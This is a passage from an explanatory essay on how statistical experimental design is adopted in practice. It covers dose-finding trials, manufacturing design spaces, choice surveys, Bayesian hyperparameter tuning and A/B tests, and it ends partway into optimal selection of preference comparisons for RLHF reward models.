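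| Protocols posted 2017–2023 | 58 | 3+3 66%, CRM or table-based 19% | Villacampa and colleagues |
| Phase I, 2021–2024 | 367 | Bayesian 48% rising to 75% | OncoDaily |
| All phases, registered 2004–2024 | 84,850 | Bayesian 0.75% | Lopez-Rey and colleagues |

The last figure is weak evidence about dose-finding. Most cancer trials aren't designed to find a maximum tolerated dose, so they don't need the CRM or BOIN. The reviewers' search terms also included BOIN but not the CRM, and a registry entry need not mention the design. Their count is better evidence of where Bayesian methods are used. A single hospital, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, sponsored 212 of the 640 Bayesian trials they found. Its statisticians also distribute the BOIN software. Like Rothamsted, MD Anderson both employs the statisticians and runs the trials.

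The other figures differ partly because "not 3+3" covers several designs. In 42 per cent of the trials that Le Tourneau and colleagues examined, doctors used accelerated titration, which typically treats one patient per dose until the first toxicity and then switches to 3+3. Accelerated titration also follows a fixed rule, so a fall in the share of 3+3 need not mean a rise in statistical modelling. "Bayesian" is a broad category too, and includes BOIN and similar tables as well as the CRM.

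Reviews of published trials also lag behind current practice, because trials are designed several years before they are published. Li and colleagues' 74 per cent mostly describes choices made before 2021, while Bhamidipati and colleagues looked at protocols from 2021 to 2024. The two samples also came from different sources. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) describes Bhamidipati's sample as industry-sponsored, and *A Review of Early-Phase Trial Design in the Era of Project Optimus* (Targeted Oncology, 2025) suggests that it came from the trial network of the Sarah Cannon Research Institute, where Bhamidipati works. Sponsorship alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because Li and colleagues found no significant difference in design between industry and academic trials.

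Bayesian designs have probably become normal for companies that plan trials with a large, experienced network, while 3+3 is still common elsewhere. The share of all new phase I trials that use Bayesian designs is probably well above the 10 per cent in the published record and below 75 per cent.

Riviere and colleagues found 491 papers that proposed a new dose-finding design between 1990 and September 2025. More than 60 per cent of these designs were model-based and fewer than 10 per cent were simple rules, whereas doctors mostly use simple rules. A lack of better designs has therefore not been the obstacle for a long time.

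### What the regulators changed

Regulators' approval did little by itself to change practice. North and colleagues report that European guidance in 2006 and American guidance in 2011 recommended considering alternatives to 3+3, yet 94 per cent of the 172 trials from 2012 to 2014 still used rule-based designs. *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* (Pallmann, Bedding and colleagues, 2018) found that regulators generally favoured trials that change course as results come in, although use of such trials lagged far behind the statistical literature. Some trialists surveyed in *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* (Love, Brown and colleagues, 2017) wrongly believed that regulators preferred the old rules.

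In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared BOIN "fit for purpose" for dose-finding, so a company that proposed it no longer had to wonder whether the agency would accept the method. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues credit this decision with increasing BOIN's use. That year the FDA also started Project Optimus, a campaign to change how companies choose doses of cancer drugs.

Project Optimus questions the aim of the trials more than their statistics. Many newer drugs act on a particular molecular target, and above a certain dose they may cause more harm without working any better. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the example of sotorasib, which the FDA first approved at 960 mg a day. In a later randomised comparison, patients also responded to 240 mg, although the researchers did not formally test one dose against the other. The FDA's non-binding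 guidance of August 2024 recommends that companies compare several doses, ideally by assigning patients to them at random.

Project Optimus may have contributed to the rise from 48 to 75 per cent, since the timing fits, but nearly half of the trials already used Bayesian designs in 2021, when the project had only just begun. The project's aims also match these designs less well. In their basic forms, BOIN and the CRM use only toxicity data to find a maximum dose, as 3+3 does, and a company could run a 3+3 trial first and then do the randomised comparison of two doses that the FDA wants. Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, calls designs that use only toxicity data structurally incapable of finding the best dose.

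The project probably had a more direct effect on plans for comparing doses. Bhamidipati says in Targeted Oncology's *FDA's Project Optimus Drives Increased Dose Optimization in Early Trials* (2025) that fewer than 20 per cent of protocols mentioned such a plan in 2021, but the "vast majority" did in 2024. Subbiah's summary puts the figure at 30 per cent across the study's 367 trials. Both can be right only if few of those trials date from 2024 or if the rise came very late, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

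Project Optimus may still have helped the Bayesian designs indirectly. A company that has to justify its dose to the FDA needs more patients at several doses and a statistician from the start, and with a statistician already involved, using BOIN takes little extra work. However, the FDA's approval of BOIN, Project Optimus and the spread of free software happened at about the same time, and the audits can't separate their effects.

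The most recent guidance came too late to explain any of these figures. In January 2026 the FDA published a draft on Bayesian methods, also non-binding, that describes the CRM, BOIN and several relatives. Mukherjee welcomes the draft but notes that most of its detail on dose-finding concerns the maximum tolerated dose. The draft cites designs that weigh benefit against toxicity, including an extension of BOIN called BOIN12, but doesn't explain how to evaluate them, and the 2021 decision on BOIN doesn't cover BOIN12. A company that wants to follow Project Optimus therefore has less regulatory certainty than one that uses BOIN to find the maximum tolerated dose. ICH E20, a 2025 international draft on adaptive trials, concentrates on the later trials that confirm whether a drug works.

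### Manufacturing and the design space

In manufacturing, drug companies face the same kind of problem as Box's chemists. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and companies agree on technical guidelines, encourages Quality by Design. Under this approach, a company learns how its materials and process settings affect the product and controls the ones that matter, so it relies less on testing finished batches. The main guideline, ICH Q8, dates from 2005, and its current version from 2009.

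Q8's central idea is the design space, a "multidimensional combination and interaction of input variables" and process settings that the company has shown will assure quality. The company proposes a design space and the regulator assesses it. After approval, the company can adjust its settings anywhere within that space without the regulator treating this as a change to the process.

Q8 distinguishes a design space from a set of acceptable ranges that the company found by varying one setting at a time. The chemist's fitted surface from the earlier example shows why. It peaks at a yield of 70 per cent, at 185 °C and 85 minutes. If she needs at least 68 per cent, she can vary the temperature alone by 10 °C, or the time alone by 14 minutes, in either direction. But at 195 °C and 71 minutes, where each setting is within its own range, the predicted yield is 64.6 per cent. She needs the interaction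 term to work out which combinations of temperature and time give at least 68 per cent.

The guideline invites companies to do this but does not require it. All applicants must identify what is critical to product quality and justify how they will control it, but they can still file fixed settings or ordinary ranges. A design space gives a company more freedom to adjust its process, but it requires extra experiments and a more complicated application. That appeals to a company that expects to make frequent adjustments, while a company with a stable process may reasonably decide that it would gain too little.

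For the same reason, the number of applications that claim a design space is a poor measure of how many companies use designed experiments. A development team can run a factorial experiment, use it to choose good settings, and then file ordinary ranges because the regulatory department prefers a simple application.

### When to take blood

Computed optimal designs suit pharmacometrics better than they suit dose-finding. Pharmacometrics is the mathematical modelling of what the body does to a drug and what the drug does to the body. After an injection, the concentration of many drugs in the blood falls roughly as C₀e^(−kt), where C₀ is the starting concentration and *k* is the rate at which the body removes the drug. If a nurse can take two samples and the measurement error is constant, the D-optimal plan is to take one immediately and the other after a time 1/*k*, which is about 8.7 hours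 for a drug with a half-life of six hours.

Moving the second sample to a more convenient time, 12 hours, leaves the plan 94 per cent efficient. At 24 hours, when most of the drug has gone, efficiency falls to 47 per cent, and the trial needs about twice as many patients for the same precision. The plan is only locally optimal, meaning that it is optimal for an assumed value of *k*, but by the time a company tests the drug in a large group it usually has a good estimate of *k* from earlier patients.

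The model is also more trustworthy than a guessed toxicity curve, because the analyst can check its shape against frequent samples from the first volunteers. Taking fewer samples is especially useful in trials with small children, from whom doctors can take only a little blood. The person planning the trial is often already a modeller with access to specialist programs such as PFIM and PopED. These programs can assign different sampling times to different groups of patients, so that the trial covers the whole curve even though each patient gives only a few samples. Clinics rarely take blood at exactly the planned minute, so a practical plan gives the nurse a time window for each sample.

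## What practitioners say stops them

Modellers who plan blood samples usually have the training and software that an optimal design requires. Many other experimenters lack one or both, but that may not be the real reason they keep to simpler methods. To find out why, researchers have asked engineers and people who run dose-finding trials, label text for machine learning, or tune machine-learning models.

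### Four groups and their reasons

Tanco, Viles and colleagues (2007) posted a questionnaire to more than 760 manufacturers in the Basque Country, all with over 50 employees, and received 138 replies (18 per cent). About 95 per cent of the firms ran experiments. Of these, 80 per cent changed one factor at a time and 20 per cent followed a set statistical method. When asked what hindered the use of designed experiments, 43 per cent chose not knowing the theory and 37 per cent chose the lack of a clear method for applying it.

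The same researchers then looked beyond the Basque Country. *Barriers faced by engineers when applying design of experiments* (Tanco, Viles and colleagues, 2009) sorts 16 barriers from the literature into business, educational and technical ones. For *Why is not design of experiments widely used by engineers in Europe?* (Tanco, Viles and colleagues, 2010), 101 academics, consultants and practitioners judged how much each barrier mattered. They considered low managerial commitment and engineers' weakness in statistics the most important barriers, and business barriers the most important group.

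Love and colleagues wrote to 200 people interested in dose-finding trials, and 79 (40 per cent) replied, mostly statisticians and chief investigators (the doctors who lead trials). The response rate was 23 per cent among clinical academics working with the drug company AstraZeneca and nearly half in the other two groups. The most common barriers respondents reported to model-based designs such as the CRM were lack of training (57 per cent), chief investigators' preference for rules such as 3+3 (53 per cent) and limited resources for design work before a trial is funded (50 per cent).

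Text annotators label sentences or documents to train a model. Active selection, which machine-learning researchers call active learning, is meant to reduce the number of labels the model needs. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who work on language processing. The invitation went out through mailing lists and social media, so nobody knows how many people saw it; 171 began the questionnaire and 144 finished it. Of the 120 who had used some computational method to cope with a shortage of labels, 63 had used active selection, and the other 57 explained why they had not. An earlier survey, *A Web Survey on the Use of Active Learning* (Tomanek and Olsson, 2009), found 11 users among 54 respondents (20 per cent). Another 93 people started that questionnaire without finishing it.

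People who train machine-learning models choose hyperparameters, settings such as how strongly the model adjusts after each batch of examples. Some tune them by hand, and others use grid search (a full factorial) or random search. Bayesian optimisation uses all the results so far to pick the next settings, much as the CRM picks the next dose, and it often needs fewer trials. Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, interviewed 20 practitioners and then ran an online survey. They recruited partly through social media, so this survey has no response rate either. Of the 71 people who answered its questions about goals, only 31 completed the whole questionnaire.

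| Reason | Engineers | Dose-finding trialists | Text annotators | People tuning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Ignorance of the theory, 43%; weak statistics | Lack of training, 57% | Too little expertise, 49% | Avoid methods they don't understand |
| Set-up time | — | Limited resources before funding, 50% | Work of building the system, 37% | Want to save effort, 76% |
| Management support | Low managerial commitment | Chief investigators prefer 3+3, 53% | Not among the listed answers | Follow the habits of their research group |
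| Tools | No clear method to follow, 37% | 8 of 30 statisticians had no software | Knew of no suitable tool, 32% | Prefer what is already installed |
| Doubt about the gain | — | Past trials were slower or larger | Not convinced of savings, 25%; couldn't estimate them, 21% | Some expect to do better by hand |
| Other goals | — | Data on other doses | Avoiding a biased sample, 18% | Understanding the model, 69%; meeting an audience's expectations, 58% |

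The percentages are not comparable across columns because the engineers chose one answer from a list, the trialists rated every item, and the annotators could tick as many as they liked. The figures for people tuning models show how many had pursued each goal, not how many complained about a method.

### Who filled in the questionnaires

Most of the respondents already had an interest in the methods. More than half of the replies to Love and colleagues came from people who had registered for a workshop on dose-finding. About half of all respondents had worked on a trial that used an alternative to rule-based designs, when very few published trials used one. Romberg and colleagues emailed 601 people who had published papers on active selection. When they left out the 33 respondents who had come through personal emails, the share who had used active selection fell from 53 to 40 per cent.

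Even 40 per cent is too high to compare with the 20 per cent of 2009, because it leaves out people who had never used any computational method to make up for missing labels. Among everyone who finished the newer survey, apart from those 33, about 32 per cent had used active selection. Use has probably grown, but both samples are small and non-random.

Having a stake in the method can also bias the reasons people give. The 101 people who ranked the engineers' barriers included consultants and academics, who were partly explaining other people's behaviour. A consultant whose client turns down a designed experiment may well blame low managerial commitment, while the manager might say the consultant never showed it was worth the money. The researchers also had something to promote. Tanco and colleagues reported that 76 per cent of Basque firms felt they needed a methodology, then presented their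 own. Love and colleagues wrote their paper to encourage model-based designs.

Romberg and colleagues did not offer "my manager refused" or "random selection worked well enough" as answers, so the absence of these reasons from the results is little evidence that they are rare. People may also be poor judges of what influences them. Several of Hasebrook and colleagues' interviewees said they had chosen a method because their group or their readers expected it, but survey respondents rated social influences as less relevant than their own knowledge or technical conditions.

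### Training and permission

Lack of skill is the most common complaint in three of the four groups, and some of it is certainly real. Only a third of the Basque firms claimed to know even "something" about designed experiments. But among the trialists, 25 of 30 chief investigators said they had access to a statistician who could support a design that wasn't rule-based, so most of their teams could have got help even if they needed training.

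Training people in statistical methods does not guarantee that they will use them. *Design of experiments in the service industry* (Antony, Viles and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 109 people in more than 20 countries, inviting Six Sigma black belts, other improvement specialists and academics. Over 40 per cent of the improvement professionals in services had never run a designed experiment, although some had probably studied the subject for a certificate. *Introducing Statistical Thinking to the Food Industry* followed eight Norwegian food companies in a 1997 training programme on simple statistical tools. Success depended on several things besides the training, including how involved management was. Eight companies is a small sample, but this study observed what happened after training, whereas the surveys collected opinions about what training might do.

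The Basque survey also gives some support to the complaint about managers. Of the firms that used Six Sigma, 39 per cent had applied designed experiments, compared with 18 per cent of the others. Six Sigma brings both training and pressure from managers, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. Firms that already liked statistics may also have been more likely to adopt it.

Practitioners who cite "lack of training" may have soundly judged that the gain from it is too small. Suppose an engineer needs ten working days to learn factorial design, and each designed experiment then saves him two days. He would recover the learning time in five months if he runs one experiment a month, but in five years if he runs one a year. An engineer who runs one a year can truthfully tick "lack of training", but a free course would not help him much, because the main burden is his time rather than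 the fee.

Differences between large and small firms fit this reasoning. In the Basque Country, 29 per cent of large firms had applied designed experiments, compared with 18 per cent of small and medium firms. Among the firms that had applied them, 39 per cent of the large ones did so frequently, compared with 6 per cent of the small and medium ones. Frequent users therefore made up about 11 per cent of all large firms and 1 per cent of all small and medium firms. Large firms probably run more experiments, but they are also more likely to employ a statistician, and either difference could help explain the gap.

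Romberg and colleagues asked annotators who didn't use active selection whether they would consider it in future. Of the 56, 30 said yes, 21 said they didn't know enough to answer, and only one said no. More should have said no if many of them had weighed the method and found the gain too small. But it takes no effort to tell a researcher that you would consider something.

### Doubts about the gain

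In their free-text comments, the trialists complained most often that a model-based trial had been slower or larger than a typical 3+3 trial. Some also found that refitting the model required real-time data, which delayed decisions. The complaint about size is plausible, since 3+3 used the fewest patients in North and colleagues' simulations. Love and colleagues reply that model-based designs are meant to find the right dose more often, and were never certain to make phase I trials smaller. This is a good answer for a drug's sponsor, but a doctor with a fixed budget for one trial may still prefer the smaller one.

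Annotators have a different problem. Unlike the chemist with her factorial, they can't work out the saving in advance. The benefit of active selection depends on the task, the model and the selection rule. To measure it, a team would have to label a random sample as well, and that would use up some of the money it hoped to save. Romberg and colleagues cite research in which active selection could do worse than random selection, so a cautious project leader has some evidence on her side. (Their main text gives 14 and 12 per cent for the two kinds of doubt in the table, but those are the numbers of people.)

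Doubt was also common in 2009. Tomanek and Olsson report that 20.5 per cent of 43 non-users were not convinced that active selection would work well for them or reduce their effort. But most of the reported percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of people out of 43. Respondents could give several answers, and the percentages do fit a total of 73 answers. If they are shares of answers, 15 of the 43 non-users had doubts, or about 35 per cent.

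Some of those respondents objected more specifically that active selection would reduce the number of items to label but not the total time. It often picks items that are hard for the model, and these may be hard for people too. If a team labels 700 items instead of 1,000 but each takes 40 per cent longer, the labelling takes 98 per cent of the original time. In the newer survey, 37 of the 63 users named hard cases as an obstacle, more than named any other.

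Respondents who had tried active selection were mostly satisfied with it. Of 33 projects that started in 2020 or later, they called 30 successful and said active selection had been as effective as intended in 22. They would use it again in 28 cases. They had chosen the method themselves and often had some expertise, so the typical non-user might get worse results.

### Goals other than efficiency

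In Hasebrook and colleagues' survey, 97 per cent of respondents wanted better performance from their models, but 69 per cent also wanted to understand the model. Interviewees said that tuning by hand helped because they could form a hunch about a setting, test it at once and see what changed. One team that had altered a standard architecture kept to manual tuning because it didn't know what problems to expect, and mistakes are easier to spot when results come back quickly. Box's chemists at ICI wanted much the same freedom to test hunches as they arose.

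Wanting to understand a model is a weaker reason to avoid factorial designs than to avoid automatic search, because a factorial design can show how the model's settings interact. Yet survey respondents found grid search, which is a factorial design, unhelpful for understanding their models. A grid over many settings takes more runs than most people can manage, and respondents may have picked the best result without analysing the rest. They did find Bayesian optimisation useful for understanding their models, although it is often called a black box. One interviewee used it to learn which region held the good settings.

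Other interviewees needed to justify their choice of method to somebody. Two academics used grid search, which their readers already knew, because they thought Bayesian optimisation was uncommon in their fields and would need explaining in papers about something else. Grid search may have taken more computing time, but it spared them that explanation and perhaps an argument with a reviewer. That could be a reasonable trade for someone whose career depends on publishing.

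Some trialists gave a scientific reason for not using the CRM. It concentrates patients near the target dose, and they wanted more data on the other doses to study how the drug's effects changed with dose.

### Who pays for planning and who gains

Planning takes time up front, while the benefit of better data comes later and often goes to someone else. If a planner does all the work but receives a fifth of the benefit, the total benefit has to be worth five times the effort before planning is in their interest. Each person can therefore reasonably refuse to plan, even when the organisation as a whole loses by it.

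In university dose-finding trials, a statistician has to simulate a model-based design before the trial has funding. If one application in four succeeds, the team simulates four designs for every trial it runs. The better dose mainly benefits the patients and sponsors of later trials, while the doctor who runs the dose-finding trial may notice only that it needed more patients.

A drug company that runs both the early and the late trials pays for the planning but also for any mistakes. According to Love and colleagues, many companies switched to model-based designs because inaccurate doses from 3+3 trials had caused later trials to fail. AstraZeneca has used model-based designs for all its early dose-escalation trials in cancer since 2014. Roche wrote its own software, and Boehringer Ingelheim set up a group of expert statisticians and supplied template text for protocols. Each company paid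 much of the set-up cost centrally, as Rothamsted had, so individual teams did not have to.

These examples come from co-authors who worked at the three companies, and they may not be typical, because Li and colleagues found no significant difference between industry and academic trials. So a company with a stake in the later trials has a reason to change, but many seem not to have changed.

Shared computers can create a similar mismatch in machine learning, because a researcher who spends a week setting up an efficient tuning method uses her own time, while her colleagues get part of the computing time she saves. One scientist told Hasebrook and colleagues that he tuned by hand simply to avoid arguing with coworkers over the machines. If the laboratory installs the method for everyone, the researcher no longer has to give up her own time to save theirs. About 90 per cent of the survey respondents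 who rated such influences said they considered whether a method was ready to use.

A text annotation team that labels the items its own model finds hardest may need fewer labels, but the collection becomes less useful to people with other purposes. If 5 per cent of customer reviews are sarcastic and the model struggles with sarcasm, sarcastic reviews might make up 30 per cent of the labelled set. Anyone who later used that set to estimate how common sarcasm is would overestimate it unless they corrected for the selection. Several of Tomanek and Olsson's respondents wanted a collection that could serve many purposes, so they had good reason to avoid active selection even if it would have saved them work.

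## Choice surveys and automatic tuning: designs delivered by software

A ready-to-use method can spread among people who could not have derived it. Efficient designs have become common in choice surveys and in tuning computer systems, where software computes them.

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between described options, such as two laptops that differ in processor, disk size and price. A researcher can use many such choices to estimate how much more buyers would pay for a faster processor. *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments* (Bliemer and Rose, 2021) reports that the method is widely accepted in transport, health, marketing and environmental economics. The format resembles preference data, except that the researcher builds each option from a short list of attributes, which are the factors of the experiment.

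### Sixteen questions out of 23,220

Even a short list of attributes produces far too many questions to ask. *Preferences for digital health services among patients with chronic kidney disease* describes each service by six attributes, three with two levels each and three with three. That makes 216 possible services and 216 × 215/2 = 23,220 pairs. The researchers used Stata, a statistics package, to pick 16 pairs, and each patient answered eight of them plus two questions that checked for careless answers.

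Some pairs are much more informative than others. Suppose a researcher wants to know how patients weigh pain relief against price. She guesses that better relief is worth 2 units to them and a lower price 1.5 units. In the usual model, the logit, the share of people who choose option A is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−V)),

where V is A's value minus B's. If A offers better relief at a lower price, V is 3.5 and 97 per cent should choose it. If A offers better relief at a higher price, V is 0.5 and 62 per cent should choose it. The information matrix is built up much like the chemist's X′X, but each question now has a weight of p(1 − p). The weight is 0.03 for the obvious question and 0.24 for the trade-off, about eight times as much.

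Researchers call such guesses priors. The program uses the priors, the attributes and the number of questions to search for a set of questions with a low D-error, meaning one that does well by D-optimality. One common algorithm changes a single attribute level at a time and keeps the changes that improve the design. Researchers call the result D-efficient rather than D-optimal because the search may stop before finding the best set.

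The plan's quality depends on the priors, just as the chemist's plan depended on a guessed reaction rate. If patients ignore price, 88 per cent will choose A in the trade-off question, and that question's weight will fall to 0.10. A cautious researcher can enter priors of zero, as in the kidney study, but the program then calculates as if every pair will split people evenly, so it cannot distinguish an obvious question from a trade-off. She can also request a Bayesian D-efficient design, which does well on average over a range of priors.

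Many teams get better priors from a pilot. For *Social Preferences for Orphan Drugs*, researchers in France ran a pilot with zero priors and used its estimates to design the main survey. In *Patient preferences for conservative treatment of shoulder pain*, the team started with best-guess priors and updated the design after collecting the first 10 per cent of the data. Specialist software for choice designs, such as Ngene, makes both steps easy. *The role of environmental impact in healthcare providers' choices of inhalers* used a survey platform with Ngene built in, so the researchers could design and run the survey in the same place.

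### What reviewers of health studies counted

The spread of these designs is well documented in health research. *Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Soekhai, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 301 studies from 2013 to 2017 and compared them with three earlier reviews. The last column leaves out the many studies that did not make clear how they had chosen their questions.

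| Years | Studies | D-efficient | Method unclear | D-efficient where method was clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 34 | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| 2001–2008 | 114 | 12% | 28% | 17% |
| 2009–2012 | 179 | 30% | 22% | 39% |
| 2013–2017 | 301 | 43% | 33% | 64% |

The 43 per cent includes 8 per cent with Bayesian designs. The true share for 2013–2017 probably lies between 43 and 64 per cent, since some of the unclear studies must have used D-efficient designs too.

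Growth seems to have continued. In *Over 30 Years of Discrete Choice Experiment Studies in Health Economics*, Loria-Rebolledo, Watson and colleagues found 1,560 studies from 2018 to 2024 and reported, before they had finished extracting data, that most used a D-efficient design. In *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of a much narrower topic, 13 of 25 did. Alamri, Georgiou and Stylianou (2023) say in *Discrete choice experiments* that researchers still use orthogonal designs, particularly when they have no prior information. These designs keep the attributes uncorrelated, as the chemist's factorial does.

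Computed designs went from unused to normal in this field within about twenty years, but researchers' understanding of them may not have grown as quickly. Most of the D-efficient studies that Loria-Rebolledo and colleagues found do not report their priors, which readers need to judge the design. Soekhai and colleagues found that the share of studies that did not clearly report which effects their design could estimate rose from 7 per cent in 2001–2008 to 49 per cent in 2013–2017. They suggest that software-generated designs may be one reason, though they also mention journals' word limits.

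### The cost to the person answering

A trade-off question is informative because people disagree about the answer, but that also means each person may find it hard. Efficient designs also tend to make the options differ in many attributes at once. *Issues in the Design of Discrete Choice Experiments*, a summary of a 2018 symposium, warns that people who find the questions difficult answer less consistently or resort to simple rules, such as always picking the cheaper option.

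Harder questions can cancel the statistical gain. Suppose they raise the standard deviation of the noise in people's answers by 20 per cent. In a logit model, the estimated coefficients then shrink by a sixth, while their standard errors hardly change if the options are nearly tied. The researcher needs 1.2² = 1.44 times as many answers for the same relative precision. A design expected to save 30 per cent of the answers would save nothing, because 0.7 × 1.44 is about 1.

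Bliemer and Rose describe several studies of what increases noise, one of which found that the number of attributes mattered more than any other design feature. Another found more noise with five attributes than with three. The evidence on the number of options is mixed. These studies varied the size of the questions and did not compare efficient with orthogonal designs, so they show that harder questions add noise, but not how much noise efficient designs add.

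*Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country* is more direct. Researchers in India used both kinds of design to ask people where they would seek treatment for a fever. The efficient design was more mentally demanding, which led people to take shortcuts, especially those who could not read. By contrast, *Experimental design issues in choice-based conjoint applied to patient choice in healthcare* describes a randomised comparison among patients with schizophrenia that found no overall difference in estimated preferences between the two designs. This result is reassuring about bias but does not show which design gave more precise estimates.

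Researchers can make the questions easier by forcing some attributes to be the same in both options. For *Estimating a Preference-Based Value Set for the Mental Health Quality of Life*, the team imposed this overlap first and then had the program find the most efficient design that included it. Overlap reduces statistical efficiency somewhat, but according to the symposium summary, studies with large samples can tolerate the loss. They can also do without informative priors, so the efficient design matters most to people studying small groups of patients.

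### Fit, score, run

Engineers at technology companies have a similar problem when they tune a system with many settings, because each trial may take hours of computing. Bayesian optimisation chooses the trials one at a time, in a three-step loop.

1. Fit a surrogate model, a cheap statistical stand-in for the real system, to all the results so far. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which predicts the result at any untried setting and also gives the uncertainty of that prediction.
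2. Score many candidate settings by how promising they are, counting both the prediction and the uncertainty.
3. Run the candidate with the best score, add the result to the data and start again.

Suppose the best accuracy so far is 90 per cent. The surrogate predicts 90 with a standard deviation of 0.5 for a setting close to the best one, and 89 with a standard deviation of 2 for a setting further away. Google's Vizier, a tuning service, adds 1.8 standard deviations to the prediction, so the near setting scores 90.9 and the far one 92.6. (This example omits Vizier's initial rescaling of the results.) Meta's Ax normally uses expected improvement, the average amount by which a setting would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. That gives 0.20 points for the near setting and 0.40 for the far one. Both programs would try the far setting despite its lower predicted accuracy,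 because that setting has a better chance of a large gain.

*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of tuning back to Box and Wilson's response surface methods. Both use the results so far to choose the next run. But in automatic tuning the program makes that choice, and the engineer doesn't have to assume that the response surface is a plane or a quadratic. She lists the settings, their ranges and the result she wants to improve.

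The program also handles details she may not know about. Song, Zhang and colleagues explain in *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (2024) that the plain method would waste many of its early trials on extreme combinations of settings, where uncertainty is greatest. Vizier therefore keeps the first trials fairly close to settings it has already tested, then gradually widens the search.

Song and colleagues report that Vizier has tuned more than 70 million objectives across Google. That total may include grid and random searches, which *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020) lists among Vizier's options. But the same review says that a Gaussian process method is the default in most cases, and that using the defaults takes very little effort. Meta (2025) reports that thousands of its developers use Ax, and that they have used it to choose mixtures of training data for AI models, tune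 recommender systems and design a faster-curing, low-carbon concrete for a data centre. These are the companies' own figures, but they describe routine use on a scale that few users of designed experiments in other industries could match.

*Efficient AI Experimentation with Ax*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, claims that Ax can cut computing by a factor of 10 to 100. The tutorial promotes Meta's own tool, and the saving depends on what the engineer would have done instead.

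People still use manual, grid and random search alongside these tools. Some tune by hand because it helps them understand the model, and random search can finish sooner when many machines are available. If each trial takes two hours, an engineer with 50 machines can try 50 random settings in two hours. A Bayesian search that needs only 20 trials, run one after another, uses 40 machine-hours instead of 100 but takes nearly two days. Vizier can shorten the wait by suggesting several trials at once, but it then can't use the result of one to choose the others.

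### Many simple tests at once

Web companies seem to have kept a more old-fashioned method for testing changes to their products, the A/B test. A company shows the existing version of a page to a random half of its users and a changed version to the other half, then compares the two averages. Companies generally prefer running many such tests to planning one experiment with many factors. This often isn't one-factor-at-a-time experimentation, although it looks like it.

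A company that runs ten tests at the same time, assigning users at random separately in each, is running a factorial experiment without anyone having to plan it as one. Every user counts in all ten comparisons, as each plot did in Yates's trials. If the company instead gave each test its own tenth of the users, every estimate would have ten times the variance.

Keeping the tests separate also suits the way companies work. A team can start its test when its change is ready and stop it if something breaks, without waiting for nine other teams. But a team that looks only at its own two averages will miss interactions, such as a new button colour that is invisible against another team's new background. The company has to keep apart any tests that might clash, or compare the combinations afterwards.

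A/B tests and Bayesian optimisation also suit different questions. *AExGym* (2024) distinguishes tuning continuous settings, which is what Ax mostly does, from assigning individuals to a few treatments. An engineer tuning five numerical settings in a ranking system has to search through many combinations, which isn't necessary when a designer is comparing two versions of a page. The methods can work together. Facebook (2019) listed tuning product settings among the uses of Ax, with A/B tests supplying the results.

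### Whether software came before demand

Survey researchers and engineers both got tools that ran an efficient method for them, and neither needed to know much about how it worked. An engineer sees higher accuracy within hours or days, which is good evidence that the search is working. A survey researcher sees a low D-error before anyone has answered a question, but never learns how precise an orthogonal survey would have been. Quick proof of the benefit therefore explains the spread of tuning tools better than the spread of D-efficient surveys.

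Software alone can't explain the change in surveys. At least half of the health studies in the 1990s used a design program, most often SPEED, but none used a D-efficient design. SPEED's share then fell from 38 per cent to almost nothing, while SAS, which can search for efficient choice designs, rose from zero to 12 and then 23 per cent. The share of D-efficient designs rose over the same periods, and this rise was well under way before Ngene became the most popular program in 2013–2017.

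Researchers had to use a program because nobody can sensibly pick 16 pairs out of 23,220 by hand. Once they were using one, an efficient design took little more work than an orthogonal one. A factory engineer, however, can change one factor at a time without any program. That may be why optimal-design software, though long sold to industry too, changed practice less there.

Published guidance is another possible cause of the rise in D-efficient designs. *Application of Discrete Choice Experiment in Health Care* finds that the most cited work in the field is a 2013 report on experimental design from a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. But D-efficient designs had already reached 30 per cent by 2012, so the report can't have started the rise, although it may have helped sustain it.

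At Google and Meta, demand probably came first. Both companies had many systems to tune and could afford specialists to build a tool, and most of their engineers would not have written a Gaussian process program themselves. Outside these companies, free software was not always enough. Meta released Ax publicly in 2019, but *Honegumi* (2025) reports that Ax's tutorials could hinder researchers, who often had to combine several to find what they needed. Honegumi's creators built a grid of options that writes the script, because they thought laboratory scientists would adopt Bayesian optimisation faster that way.

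## How statistical design chooses which preference comparisons to label

Researchers who run choice surveys write the options themselves, but developers of language models have to choose among answers that a model has written. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual routine, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and the developer picks two of them at random for people to compare. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) links the idea of calculating which items to compare to work on experimental design by Graßhoff and Schwabe from 2008.

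### The information in one comparison

The calculation needs numbers, but an answer is text, so developers can feed the prompt and the answer to a language model and record the values that reach its last layer. These values are called the answer's features. Gemma-7b, an open model from Google, produces 3,072 features for each answer. Most design methods assume that an answer's reward (its quality score) is a weighted sum of its features, θ′φ, where φ is the list of features and θ is the list of unknown weights.

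The Bradley-Terry model applies the logit formula from the choice surveys to these rewards. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ′z)),

where z is A's features minus B's. If the two rewards are equal, p is 0.5, and if A's is higher by 2.94, p is 0.95.

Each comparison has the same weight, p(1 − p), as a question in a choice survey. To see where the weight comes from, let y be 1 if the rater picks A and 0 if she picks B. The log-likelihood of the label is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to θ is (y − p)z. Statisticians define the information in an observation as the variance of this derivative. Since y has variance p(1 − p), the information is

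p(1 − p)zz′.

The information matrix is the sum of these terms over all comparisons. The table shows how the weight changes when z is fixed.

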